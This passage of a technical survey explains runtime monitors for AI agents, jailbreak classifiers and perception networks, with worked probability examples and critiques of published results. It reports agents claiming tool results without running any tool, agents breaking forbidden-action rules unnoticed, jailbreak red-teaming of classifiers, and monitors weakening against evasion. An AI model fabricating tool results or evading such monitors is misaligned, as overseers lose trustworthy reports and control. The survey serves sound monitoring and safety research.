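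A tool call is a convenient place to intervene because it has a fixed format and no effect until the software executes it. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that holds back each call and checks it against the written instructions for the task. For example, the monitor turns a general instruction to validate data before using it into a check on the specific item the agent is about to use. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) adds that a monitor must distinguish a rejected attempt from a completed effect. If a monitor blocks a call that would delete a database, the database still exists, and the next monitor would learn from a wrong label if the log recorded only the call.

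### Why failures are hard to label

A simulator can measure an aircraft's distance from the centreline, but whether an agent did what the user wanted is often a matter of judgement, and the usual ways of judging can be badly wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 33,583 recorded runs in which 13 agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The benchmark's reference answers mostly described the task ("Event deleted") without giving the correct result, so comparing runs with them could not show whether a reported temperature was right or whether the agent had called the weather tool at all.

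Gurram wrote a program that recomputes the correct results from the simulated tools, then checks the agent's calls, their parameters, any changes to stored data, and the values in the final answer. On the same 306 runs, one model was right 63.4% of the time according to a simple text comparison and 5.6% according to this program. Some agents reported tool results without executing any tool, in up to 42.5% of runs for one model. Much of this came from the test software, which accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same message but never executed the request.

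Human labels were also unreliable. Three people labelled 100 runs and all agreed on 91. The program could check 85 of the 100 and disagreed with the majority label on 18. The recomputed results supported the program in 16 of those cases and were ambiguous in the other two. The people had seen the same uninformative references as the automatic judges, so they could agree with each other and still be wrong. A monitor trained on such labels would learn their mistakes, and testing it on labels from the same source would not reveal this.

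### Predicting the probability of staying safe

Engineers can avoid part of the labelling problem by restricting the monitor to unsafe states that they can define exactly. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three *predicates*, or yes-or-no tests, check whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a symbolic state, and a recorded run becomes a sequence of these states.

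ProbGuard counts the transitions between each pair of states in the recorded runs and turns the counts into a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. Because a few runs won't contain every possible transition, it adds one to the count of each transition the engineers consider possible. If all ten visits to a state led to the same successor but a second successor is possible, the second gets a probability of 1/12 instead of zero.

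From the chain, a verification tool calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. Suppose that with the stove on and the robot in the kitchen, the robot turns the stove off with probability 0.7 and leaves with probability 0.3. Once outside, it returns with probability 0.8 and otherwise exceeds the time limit. If *u* is the probability of a violation from the kitchen and *v* the probability from outside, then

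*u* = 0.3*v* and *v* = 0.8*u* + 0.2,

so *u* is about 0.08 and *v* about 0.26. The probability of staying safe is 0.92 in the kitchen and 0.74 outside. With an alarm threshold of 0.9, the monitor intervenes as soon as the robot leaves, but with a threshold of 0.7, it stays silent until the time limit has passed.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model. They used seven scenarios that each ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and a separate set of safe runs from six scenarios.

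| Alarm if the probability of staying safe is below | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The monitor gave some warning before every violation, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues count as a detection rate of 100%. But at the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, and one came a hundredth of a second before. Computing the probability takes about a tenth of a second, and they suggest doing so only once or twice a second. Most of these late warnings are missed failures by the definition used here, because no car could act on them. The warning of 38.66 seconds comes from a setting at which the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run.

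They learned each chain from only 30 runs, but calculated that estimating the driving risks to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs per scenario, and that a stronger guarantee for the household tasks would take 530 to 100,000. (A later section explains such bounds.) More runs would not correct a bad choice of predicates. If two situations share a symbolic state but differ in danger, the chain assigns both the same risk, just as the static TaxiNet monitor assigned the same risk to every clear morning.

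### The comparison with random stopping

The household experiments used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. When ProbGuard predicted a low probability of staying safe, it could either stop the run or add a warning to the agent's instructions that gave the rule at risk and the reason for the prediction. The agent could ignore the warning.

Stopping runs always makes an agent look safer, because a stopped agent can do no further harm. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 wrong. A monitor that withholds 400 answers at random will withhold about 200 wrong ones, so the share of questions that receive a wrong answer falls from 50% to about 30%. But about half of the answers the agent still gives are wrong, as before. A useful monitor must therefore do better than one that intervenes equally often at random.

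Gurram applied this test to a monitor that uses hand-written rules to withhold the answer when a run looks suspicious. The monitor takes about 7 microseconds per run and reduces the number of wrong answers. It looked useful when answers were scored against reference answers, but it did no better than random abstention when Gurram scored them with the checking program. A developer who looked only at the fall in wrong answers would have missed this and deployed the monitor.

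The last column below gives the unsafe rate that would result if enough runs were cancelled at random before starting to leave the same share of tasks completed. It is calculated from the figures of Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, who do not make this comparison.

| ProbGuard's response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs with random cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
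| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 33.5% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 28.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13.9% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 7.1% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 32.7% |

ProbGuard passes at every threshold. At the strictest setting, it reduces the unsafe rate by 94%, but the agent completes only one task in ten, so random cancellation would account for most of the reduction. The written warning gives the best result in the table, with less than half the unsafe rate expected from random cancellation and four fifths of the completed tasks kept. Unlike stopping a run, a warning works only if the agent responds to it.

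### Splitting states that are too coarse

Engineers wrote ProbGuard's predicates by hand, using about 200 lines of code for the household tasks. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning the predicates from recorded runs and refining them when they are too coarse. The method records the agent's variables at every tool call and sorts the records with a decision tree whose leaves are the symbolic states. For an agent that reads and writes files, the tree's first test might be whether the agent has written any files yet.

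The tree selects its tests by information gain about the agent's next tool call instead of a safety label. Suppose that in 100 records the agent reads next in 50 and writes next in the other 50, an uncertainty of 1 bit. A test that splits them into one group with 45 reads and 5 writes and another with 5 reads and 45 writes leaves 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53. Every log contains the next tool call, so this method needs no safety labels, but the next call is only a stand-in for safety. An agent about to delete a temporary file and one about to delete a customer's records may call the same tool next, in which case separating them adds no information gain.

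The states and the recorded tool calls then form a *Markov decision process*, which is a Markov chain with choices added, here the agent's choice of tool. Verification software calculates the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools. Koohestani and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the lowest probability of failure passes a threshold. This alarm will tend to come late, because that probability is calculated as if the agent will make the safest choice at every later step.

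The method refines the model without new simulated runs. When the verification tool finds a path to failure, the method looks for it in the logs. If no recorded run contains the path, it may exist only because one leaf combines two different situations, for example if some runs enter the leaf from one side and others leave it on the other. The method then splits the leaf where the path and the logs diverge. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that a path missing from the logs may still be possible, in which case the refinement would remove a real danger from the model because it hadn't happened yet.

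Koohestani and colleagues had not yet implemented the refinement step of this loop when they published. Their prototype learns the first tree and calculates the probabilities. They tested it on 1,000 ordinary sequences of randomised file operations and 1,000 with deliberate anomalies. It detected unusual sequence lengths and unusual ratios of reads to writes, but raised many false alarms about the ratio. They attribute these false alarms to overly coarse states, which the refinement is meant to correct. They give no error rates, and random file operations are little evidence of how a real agent behaves.

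### Selecting rules and accumulating evidence

Another approach starts with thousands of candidate predicates and uses data to select which to keep. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) monitor a coding agent that repairs faults in open-source software. They want to stop runs that are going to fail, mainly to save computation. A language model proposed predicates such as "three consecutive tool calls fail", and a program varied their thresholds and time windows. This produced 2,678 predicates, or 5,356 with their negations.

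A search program combined them into a monitor of seven rules, and the monitor *fires* at a step if any of the seven applies. One rule requires at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps. Another applies whenever the agent had made fewer than three edits up to eight steps earlier, so it applies near the start of every run. Since single firings mean little, the search looked for rules that fire during a much larger share of the steps in failed runs than in successful ones. In the training data, the share rose above 0.68 in only 3 of the 34 successful runs, and it never fell below 0.88 in 59 of the 146 failed ones. (The search measured the shares from step 50 onwards.)

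The deployed monitor adds up the evidence like a gambler who bets that the run will fail. It starts with a stake of 1 and, at each step, multiplies it by

e^(λ*X*) / (1 − *p* + *p*e^λ),

where *X* is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it doesn't, *p* = 0.78 is the midpoint between the two shares, and λ is about 0.33. A firing multiplies the stake by about 1.065, and a step without one multiplies it by 0.77, which cancels about four firings. The monitor stops the run when the stake reaches 1/0.01 = 100, but never before step 50. If it fires at every step, this happens at step 73.

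The parameter of 0.01 would limit the false-alarm rate to 1% if the average firing probability in successful runs never exceeded *p*, because the chance of ever multiplying a stake by 100 in a fair game is at most 1%. Any successful run in which the average exceeds *p* adds to the risk, as does choosing the rules and *p* using a limited number of runs. Chen and colleagues' theorem therefore bounds the false-alarm rate by the sum of the parameter, which covers the betting, and a second term for the learning. In their illustration, a learning term of 0.02 and a parameter of 0.01 give a bound of 0.03.

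The theorem has two main conditions. Future runs must be statistically interchangeable with the training runs, separately for successes and failures, so the guarantee doesn't cover a new version of the agent or a different kind of task. The learning must also be stable, meaning that leaving out one training run usually has little effect on how often the learned monitor fires. Because the learning term also depends on the amount of data, the simplified bound can't go below about 34% at 90% confidence with only 34 successful runs, even if the learning is perfectly stable. The guarantee is valid, but on this data it is too weak to support a deployment decision.

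In the test, the agent failed on 98 of 120 tasks without a monitor. The monitor stopped 29 of these failed runs and wrongly stopped 3 of the 22 successful ones, a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. Because there were so few successful runs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from about 3% to 35%. The monitor reduced the text the agent read and wrote by 34%. Of the runs it did not stop, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% without a monitor.

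Random stopping is a strong baseline here because most runs fail. A monitor that stopped 32 of the 120 runs at random would stop about six successful runs on average, and three or fewer about one time in ten. The learned rules probably do better than chance, but 120 tasks are not enough to be sure.

Chen and colleagues also show why some of these errors are hard to avoid. In two test runs, the monitor fired at every step up to step 73, so its evidence was the same for both. One agent was repeating an edit that could not work and would have failed, while the other had already made a sensible change to the program's default file permissions and would have succeeded. To distinguish them, the monitor needs a predicate that measures whether a change was right, which is harder to write than one that counts errors.

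### Learning from final outcomes

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns what to look for instead of selecting it from a list. It needs to know only whether each recorded run succeeded or failed. A language model writes, once, the rules that divide every step into fields such as the tool, its arguments and its status. A neural network then sorts the steps into 16 or 32 types of event, and a second network estimates the risk from the sequence of events. Neither network needs a language model at run time.

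Huang and colleagues label each step of a run by choosing a prediction horizon and marking the step as risky if the run ends in failure within that many further steps. With a horizon of 3, the last four steps of a failed 20-step run are marked risky and the first 16 are not, even if the decisive mistake came at step 5. With an unlimited horizon, every step of the failed run is marked risky, including those before anything went wrong. In their tests, the monitor warned earlier with a longer horizon but caught fewer failures on some tasks.

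Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on recorded runs from four collections of tasks, covering web browsing, customer service, command-line work and general agent skills. They set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger a false alarm. Averaged over the horizons, the monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the collection. Some older methods caught as many failures, but only shortly before the run ended. They also asked a large language model that had not been trained for this purpose to judge a sample of 200 partial runs. It was much less accurate than PrefixGuard and would need to be called at every step.

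PrefixGuard has not been tested on tasks or agents absent from its training data. Each collection mixes runs from many agents of different ability, so the monitor may succeed partly by recognising weak agents or hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. Testing it on tasks and agents whose runs were all kept out of training would show how much of its success comes from this.

The final result of a run is also an incomplete label. Huang and colleagues wrote five rules for a simulated shop, one of which lets an agent cancel an order only while it is pending. Of 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. In those 21 runs, the shop's records were correct at the end, but the agent had attempted something the rules forbade. A monitor trained on final results learns to treat such runs as good.

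Written rules can also refine the learned monitor. Huang and colleagues compress its event histories into a diagram that an engineer can inspect, with between 5 and 32 states on average. One state had a risk of 0.138. When they added a rule that the agent must read some data between any two changes, that state split into three, with a risk of 0.098 where the agent had satisfied the rule, 0.158 where a read was still due, and 0.308 where the agent had broken the rule. The skid-mark flag had the same effect in the taxiing case.

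### Filters on production traffic

The agent monitors described so far ran on recorded or simulated tasks. Companies that operate large language models also monitor live conversations, mainly to block help with weapons or cyberattacks. These monitors have a narrower specification than agent monitors, but a few users are trying to get past them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's system, which uses two *classifiers*, separate language models trained to recognise forbidden content. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. If testing reveals a gap or a harmless topic that is wrongly blocked, the developers can refine the system by changing the list and generating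 new examples, which are text rather than simulated runs.

Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype. None of them found a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that obtains detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation. Anthropic retrained the classifiers to correct this, and reported that the new version raised refusals in production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The evidence that the new version was robust came from automated tests. The human testers had worked on the prototype, so their results do not apply directly to the new version.

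The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), corrects a weakness in the first design. The earlier output classifier examined only the answer, although whether an answer is harmful can depend on the question. The new classifier examines both together. To reduce computation, Anthropic arranged the classifiers in two stages. The first stage checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the second, which needs far more computation. If the first stage uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the second uses 100, and 1% of exchanges reach the second stage, the average is 2 units instead of 100. A false alarm in the first stage only adds some computation, so developers can make that stage very sensitive. But the second stage never checks a harmful exchange that the first one misses.

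The system also uses *linear probes*, which compute a weighted sum of the main model's own activations. The model already computes these activations to write its answer, so a probe adds very little work. Anthropic reports that the whole system uses a fortieth of the computation the new classifier would need to read everything, and that it refuses 0.05% of production traffic. Testers spent another 1,700 hours on this generation, and Anthropic reports strong protection against universal jailbreaks.

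Google DeepMind reached a similar design in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), which concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that worked on short inputs did much worse on long ones, which are routine in production because users paste in whole documents or programs. New kinds of probe solved the problem of length, but they became reliable across multi-turn conversations and other changes only when the developers also varied the training data. Combining probes with a language model that rechecks difficult cases gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. Google has since deployed probes in public versions of Gemini.

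Production traffic provides good evidence about false alarms because nearly all requests are harmless, so the overall refusal rate is close to the refusal rate for harmless requests. It provides little evidence about missed failures, because nobody labels the millions of exchanges that the monitor accepts. Developers rely on testers to find these failures, and the results depend on the testers' skill and available time. Monitors can also become less effective when someone trains or prompts a model against them, so an error rate measured on ordinary traffic may not hold when a user or model is trying to avoid detection.

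## Proofs about monitors: what is proved and on which assumptions

Tests and production traffic show how a monitor behaved on the cases it was run on, while a proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including untested ones. But a proof may rule out false alarms without ruling out missed failures, which are more dangerous, and its assumptions may not hold once the system is deployed.

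### No alarms near the training data

A box monitor raises an alarm when a neuron's output is outside the range it had on the training images. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that such monitors raised too many false alarms on a laboratory race track, probably because of small random variations, such as changes in the light during the day. Cheng considers even a 1% false-alarm rate unacceptable for automated driving.

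Henzinger and colleagues had enlarged their boxes by a fixed percentage to avoid such alarms. Cheng's method instead calculates the enlargement from the network's weights. For each training image, it computes a lower and an upper bound on each monitored neuron's output when every pixel may change by up to Δ. The monitor stores these bounds rather than the neuron's output for the original image.

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.3, and a first layer with the neurons

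*a* = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *b* = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁ + 0.25).

Their outputs are 0.7 and 0.05. If each input may change by up to 0.1, *a* can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 1.0, and *b* between 0 and 0.25. A box monitor extends its ranges to include these values. A monitor of on-off patterns records *a* as on, because its lower bound is above zero, and *b* as "either", so it accepts both 11 and 10. Each "either" doubles the number of patterns that a plain list needs for that input, but a binary decision diagram leaves out the test for that neuron. Cheng also describes a finer version that records which of four intervals each neuron's output falls into.

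The monitor's construction guarantees that when it raises an alarm, every training image differs from the current image by more than Δ in at least one pixel. Engineers can instead apply Δ to the outputs of an early layer, and the guarantee is then about closeness at that layer.

This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it too. Enlarging a box can only remove alarms, so the new monitor misses every failure that the old one missed, and possibly more. Attackers can often make a network misclassify an image by changing its pixels too little for a person to notice. If the altered image stays within Δ of a training image, the proof guarantees that the monitor will accept it and so miss the misclassification.

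The calculated bounds may also be wider than necessary. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes *a* + *b*. Adding the bounds gives a range from 0.4 to 1.25, but the true range is 0.65 to 1.0, because *a* and *b* depend on the same inputs and can't both reach their minimum, or both reach their maximum, at the same time. The excess tends to grow from layer to layer, so a monitor near the output of a deep network may accept much more than the guarantee requires. Cheng used this simple method of adding bounds and named two others, zonotopes and star sets, that can track such dependencies.

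How many false alarms the guarantee prevents has to be measured. Two photographs of the same sign can differ greatly pixel by pixel if one is shifted by a few pixels, so most new images on a road will not be within a small Δ of any training image. On the race track, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images, and the robust version on 0.125%. At ten images per second, that is one false alarm every 16 seconds for the ordinary monitor and every 80 seconds for the robust one. Cheng reports that the robust monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but does not give the rates. Some of the monitors raised no false alarms, but they raised few alarms of any kind.

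The boxes are also used in proofs about the rest of the system. According to the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), one version of the box monitor was developed for this purpose. Engineers verify part of a system assuming that certain values stay within a box, and the monitor checks this assumption at run time.

### The weakest condition on the network's outputs

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate such an assumption for TaxiNet instead of collecting it from training data. They divide the system in two. One part, *M*₁, consists of the controller and the aircraft's movement, which engineers know how to model. The other, *M*₂, consists of the camera and the neural network, which nobody can model exactly. If *P* is the specification and *A* an assumption about the network's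 outputs, the rule is

if *M*₁ satisfies *P* whenever *A* holds, and *M*₂ satisfies *A*, then *M*₁ and *M*₂ together satisfy *P*.

A program can prove the first condition from the model of *M*₁. Proving the second is not feasible, so a monitor checks it while the aircraft moves and stops the system at the first output that violates *A*.

Many assumptions would satisfy the rule, including one that forbids every output. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute the *weakest* assumption, which holds for a given camera and network exactly when the complete system is safe with them. The algorithm lets the network output anything and marks every state of the model that violates the specification as an error. Working backwards, it also marks any state from which the aircraft can reach an error before the network has another chance to prevent it. If the available observations leave several states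 possible, it treats the whole group as an error if any state in it is one. The assumption consists of the output sequences that never lead to an error.

Before this, the team runs the model with perfect estimates. If the aircraft violates the specification even then, the controller is at fault and no monitor of the network can help. The TaxiNet controller passed this check.

The specification for TaxiNet requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. The coarsest model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right bands, and the centre band extends 2.7 metres to each side of the centreline. In this model, the aircraft can point left, right or roughly straight ahead, and the controller can steer left, right or straight.

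Suppose the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right. In the model, only a left turn keeps it on the taxiway, so the weakest assumption permits every estimate that makes the controller turn left. Two of these estimates are wrong: that the aircraft is in the centre band and pointing right, and that it is in the right band and pointing straight ahead. A test that counted every wrong estimate as a failure would reject both. Păsăreanu and colleagues extract such conditions as requirements for testing and training the network, and their industrial partner was using them to decide what to require of the network.

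### When the monitor cannot observe the true position

The condition in this example refers to the aircraft's true position, which the monitor does not have. If the aircraft could measure its position directly, it would not need the network. In some systems, another sensor may supply the position. Otherwise, engineers can compute a second assumption that refers only to the network's estimates.

For the coarse TaxiNet model, this second assumption is a diagram with seven states, one for each combination of band and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model without violating the specification. The monitor uses each estimate only to predict which command the controller will issue, because the analysis allows the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong about the position. It then computes from the commands where the aircraft must be.

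The diagrams stay small for finer models. With 101 bands instead of three, the model of the controller and the aircraft has 92,709 states, but the monitor has only 301. Computing the monitor took 82 seconds on a laptop.

Within the model, this monitor is sound. It also raises no false alarms there, because it tracks the model aircraft's position exactly and rejects an estimate only if the resulting command would cause a violation. Both properties depend on the real aircraft moving as the model does. The model has no wind and no slipping wheels, and each turn moves the aircraft by exactly one band or leaves it where it is. If a gust pushes the real aircraft from the centre band into the right one, the monitor still records it as being in the centre. It will then accept an estimate that leads to a right turn, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

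The monitor also needs information about where the aircraft started. Suppose the aircraft might have started in any of the three bands, pointing straight ahead. A right turn is unsafe if the aircraft started in the right band, and a left turn is unsafe if it started in the left band, so the monitor can permit only estimates that keep the aircraft going straight. If the aircraft might have started either on the right pointing right or on the left pointing left, every command is unsafe in one of the two cases, so the monitor has to raise an alarm at once.

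Păsăreanu and colleagues prove more generally that removing quantities from what the monitor can observe makes the assumption stricter or leaves it unchanged. Sometimes no usable assumption remains. In the skid-mark case, for example, a sound monitor would have to raise the alarm on every one of the identical windows.

To find out how often the monitor would interrupt the aircraft, the team ran the network on 11,108 images and recorded how often it confused one band or heading with another. They added these rates to the model as probabilities and analysed it with PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in such models. The analysis confirmed that the monitored system satisfied both parts of the specification. In the model, the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

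The published probabilities for one version show how soon this can happen. When the aircraft was in the right band, the network placed it in the centre 40% of the time, and when the aircraft was pointing right, the network recognised this only 52% of the time. From these and the other probabilities, one can calculate that an aircraft starting in the centre has a 29% chance of turning right unnecessarily on the first step. If it does, the next estimate triggers an alarm 26% of the time. Including the other paths, the monitor stops about 8% of runs within two steps. All these alarms are justified in the model, but they would leave little of the taxiing to the network.

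The analysis treats stopping as instantaneous. The monitor rejects the last estimate before the violation, and the modelled system aborts. A real aircraft that is several metres off the centreline and pointing at the edge still needs room to stop. Engineers would have to add the braking or the fallback controller to the model and require the monitor to raise the alarm while the aircraft can still recover, which would make the assumption stricter.

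*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also analyses TaxiNet, but it represents the network by a probability distribution over its outputs for each true state of the system, rather than allowing arbitrary errors. The result is a probability of violating the specification, which is less pessimistic than a worst-case analysis. This probability is only as reliable as the images used to estimate the distributions, so if all the images show clear weather, it applies only to clear weather.

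### Taking the highest risk over a set of models

Skurka and colleagues use probabilities in the monitor itself, which estimates the risk of a violation from noisy readings. They want the monitor to be cautious, meaning that its estimate is never below the ideal monitor's. They use a *hidden Markov model*, which is a Markov chain like ProbGuard's, except that the monitor receives only an observation whose probability depends on the current state, not the state itself.

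If the model is correct, a standard calculation called *forward filtering* produces the ideal monitor. After each reading, it updates the probability of being in each state, then averages the states' risks using these probabilities as weights.

Suppose a plane is about to land and a vehicle near the runway is either parked or driving towards it. Beforehand, the probability that it is driving is *p*. The sensor reports "close" with probability 0.8 if the vehicle is driving and 0.2 if it is parked. A driving vehicle leads to a violation half the time and a parked one never does. After the reading "close", the risk is

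0.5 × 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)).

For *p* = 0.2, this is 0.25.

Engineers who have only a limited number of runs do not know *p* exactly. An *interval* hidden Markov model replaces each transition and starting probability with a lower and an upper bound, so it stands for all the ordinary models whose probabilities are within the bounds. The monitor computes the risk under each of these models and returns the maximum:

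*M*(τ) = max *R_H*(τ), over all models *H* within the bounds,

where *R_H*(τ) is the risk that forward filtering gives for the readings τ in the model *H*. If *p* is between 0.1 and 0.3, the risk is between 0.15 and 0.32, and the monitor returns 0.32.

Such a monitor is provably cautious if the true model is within the bounds. The monitor takes the maximum risk over the models within the bounds, so its estimate can't be lower than the true model's risk. If the true model is outside the bounds, the estimate can be too low. For example, with a true *p* of 0.4, the ideal monitor would estimate 0.36, but the interval monitor would estimate 0.32.

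The bounds allow infinitely many models, so they cannot all be checked individually. Setting all the dangerous transitions to their upper bounds does not always give the maximum, since changing a probability also affects which states best explain the readings. Skurka and colleagues convert the problem into one in which an opponent chooses the probabilities at each step, for which efficient algorithms exist. The computing time grows polynomially with the number of readings. In one test with 12 readings, an estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for an ordinary hidden Markov model.

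Being cautious is a weaker property than being sound. A cautious monitor may report the same risk as the ideal one, in which case it misses the same failures whenever that risk is below the alarm threshold, as with the 100 identical landings in the first section.

When the exact model is known, a program can also check a finished monitor against it. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025), by Luko van der Maas and Sebastian Junges, presents a first method for this check and uses it in a loop that learns the monitor. The paper leaves very long and unlimited sequences of readings to future work.

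### Learning the bounds

The learner needs a list of the system's states and the possible transitions between them. Engineers derive the possible transitions from knowledge such as the laws of motion. The learner also needs recorded runs that contain the true states, so in practice the data come from a simulator. Each uncertain transition starts with an interval that covers almost all probabilities, and each batch of runs narrows it.

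The update rule comes from Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. Each interval has a *strength n*, roughly the number of observations it is worth. If the system has visited a state *N* times and taken a particular transition *k* times, the new bounds are

lower = (*n* × old lower + *k*) / (*n* + *N*) and upper = (*n* × old upper + *k*) / (*n* + *N*).

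If an interval of [0.1, 0.9] has a strength of 10, and 4 of 20 visits led to the transition, the new lower bound is (1 + 4)/30 = 0.17 and the new upper bound is (9 + 4)/30 = 0.43. The strength rises to 30, so the next 20 visits will move the interval less. The full method keeps two strengths for each interval and uses the smaller one when the observed frequencies contradict the current intervals, which gives the new data more weight.

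Some states are rare, and their intervals stay wide however many ordinary runs the learner receives. Skurka and colleagues therefore choose where new simulations start. For each sequence of readings in a test set, their program computes the lowest and highest risk over all the models within the bounds. A large gap means that the monitor's estimate depends heavily on probabilities that are not known precisely. The program then picks states the system might have been in during that sequence, starts new simulations from them, and updates the intervals. It stops when the average gap falls below a chosen threshold.

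This loop searches for readings on which the remaining models disagree. It therefore doesn't require an error by the monitor, unlike the loop in the section on simulation, which searches for runs on which the monitor was wrong. Starting simulations from selected states does not distort the transition probabilities, because in a Markov model the next step depends only on the current state. But the simulator must be able to start from any given state, so these runs can't be collected on a real runway.

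### Experiments on six systems

Skurka and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems. The first is a game of snakes and ladders, used mainly as a sanity check, in which the "risk" is reaching the final square. In the *evade* systems, one robot observes another and must avoid a collision. In the *airport* systems, a plane descends towards a runway that vehicles are crossing. For four of the six, they also tested a coarse version that hid some state variables from the learner.

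| System | States | Transitions | Readings | Horizon (steps) | Interval monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 502 | 15 | 5 | Cautious, except in the coarse version |
| Evade 5-3 | 1,001 | 3,878 | 10 | 20 | Almost always cautious |
| Evade 6-3 | 2,161 | 8,667 | 12 | 20 | Refinement clearly helped in the coarse version |
| Airport A, small | 1,170 | 5,557 | 15 | 25 | Refinement made little difference |
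| Airport A, large | 10,760 | 56,577 | 125 | 35 | Far from the ideal monitor |
| Airport B, large | 21,520 | 152,170 | 125 | 35 | Not finished in 12 hours; coarse version far from the ideal monitor |

The experiments used systems whose true models were known, so the ideal monitor could be computed for comparison. On the four smaller systems, the interval monitor missed fewer violations than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, and its false-alarm rate was only slightly higher. The exception was the coarse version of snakes and ladders, where the interval monitor missed more violations than the ideal monitor at some thresholds.

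Two competing methods, a simple regression and a neural network with *conformal prediction*, learned directly from the readings without a model of the system. Conformal prediction uses separate examples to calibrate a network's outputs. Both methods were much less accurate than the interval monitor with the same number of samples. However, the comparison favours the interval monitor because its learner also received the list of states and possible transitions. The neural method was also designed for systems without random behaviour, and every test system was random. The test systems were Markov models, so the interval monitor's main assumption held exactly whenever its learner had all the state variables. The tests do not show how well the interval monitor would handle readings from a real camera.

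The comparison with an ordinary hidden Markov model, which used the observed frequencies as its probabilities, is more informative because both learners were given the same knowledge. On the smaller evade system, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, usually slightly, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. Skurka and colleagues then built a system with 15 sections that are progressively harder to reach. The rarest sections appeared only a few times in the ordinary model's data, and it sometimes assigned a low risk to very dangerous situations. The interval monitor assigned them a high risk because its intervals there were still wide.

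Refinement brought the final monitors closer to the ideal one, but how much closer varied widely. On the coarse version of the larger evade system, the learner with refinement matched the learner without it after exploring about two thirds as many states. On the small airport system, the two learners were nearly the same. On the full version of the larger evade system, learning took about 110 seconds with refinement and 220 without.

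On the large airport systems, every method, including those that used no model, produced estimates far from the ideal monitor's. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the refinement too early and that violations were too rare in these systems. They draw no strong conclusions from these results, although the interval monitor erred on the safe side. A system with 21,520 states is still tiny compared with a real runway approach, where the positions and speeds of several vehicles alone would give millions of combinations.

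### Convergence without containment

If the learner has the right state space, the method's bounds provably converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows, and the interval monitor converges to the ideal monitor. But the monitor is guaranteed to be cautious only if the true model is within the bounds, and with a finite number of samples it may not be.

In the worked example, a count of 4 in 20 visits gave the interval [0.17, 0.43]. If the true probability is 0.15, a count of four or more occurs by chance 35% of the time, and the lower bound is then above the true probability. More data do not fix this, because the interval narrows faster than the random error in the observed frequency. With a single strength of 10 and a starting interval of [0.1, 0.9], the width after *N* visits is 8/(*N* + 10), which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, while the random error shrinks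 in proportion to 1/√*N*. If the true probability is 0.2, the interval contains it about 80% of the time after 20 visits, 27% after 1,000 and 9% after 10,000. The bounds still converge to the true probability and are usually within one percentage point of it after 10,000 visits.

Suilen and colleagues acknowledge that an interval may not contain the true probability, but say that later data will correct it. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), which uses the version with one strength, notes that the learned model is not guaranteed to include the true one. The interval monitors were still nearly always cautious in the experiments, probably because the maximum runs over thousands of transitions at once and the wide intervals of rare states outweigh the misses elsewhere. The proof does not guarantee this caution on other systems.

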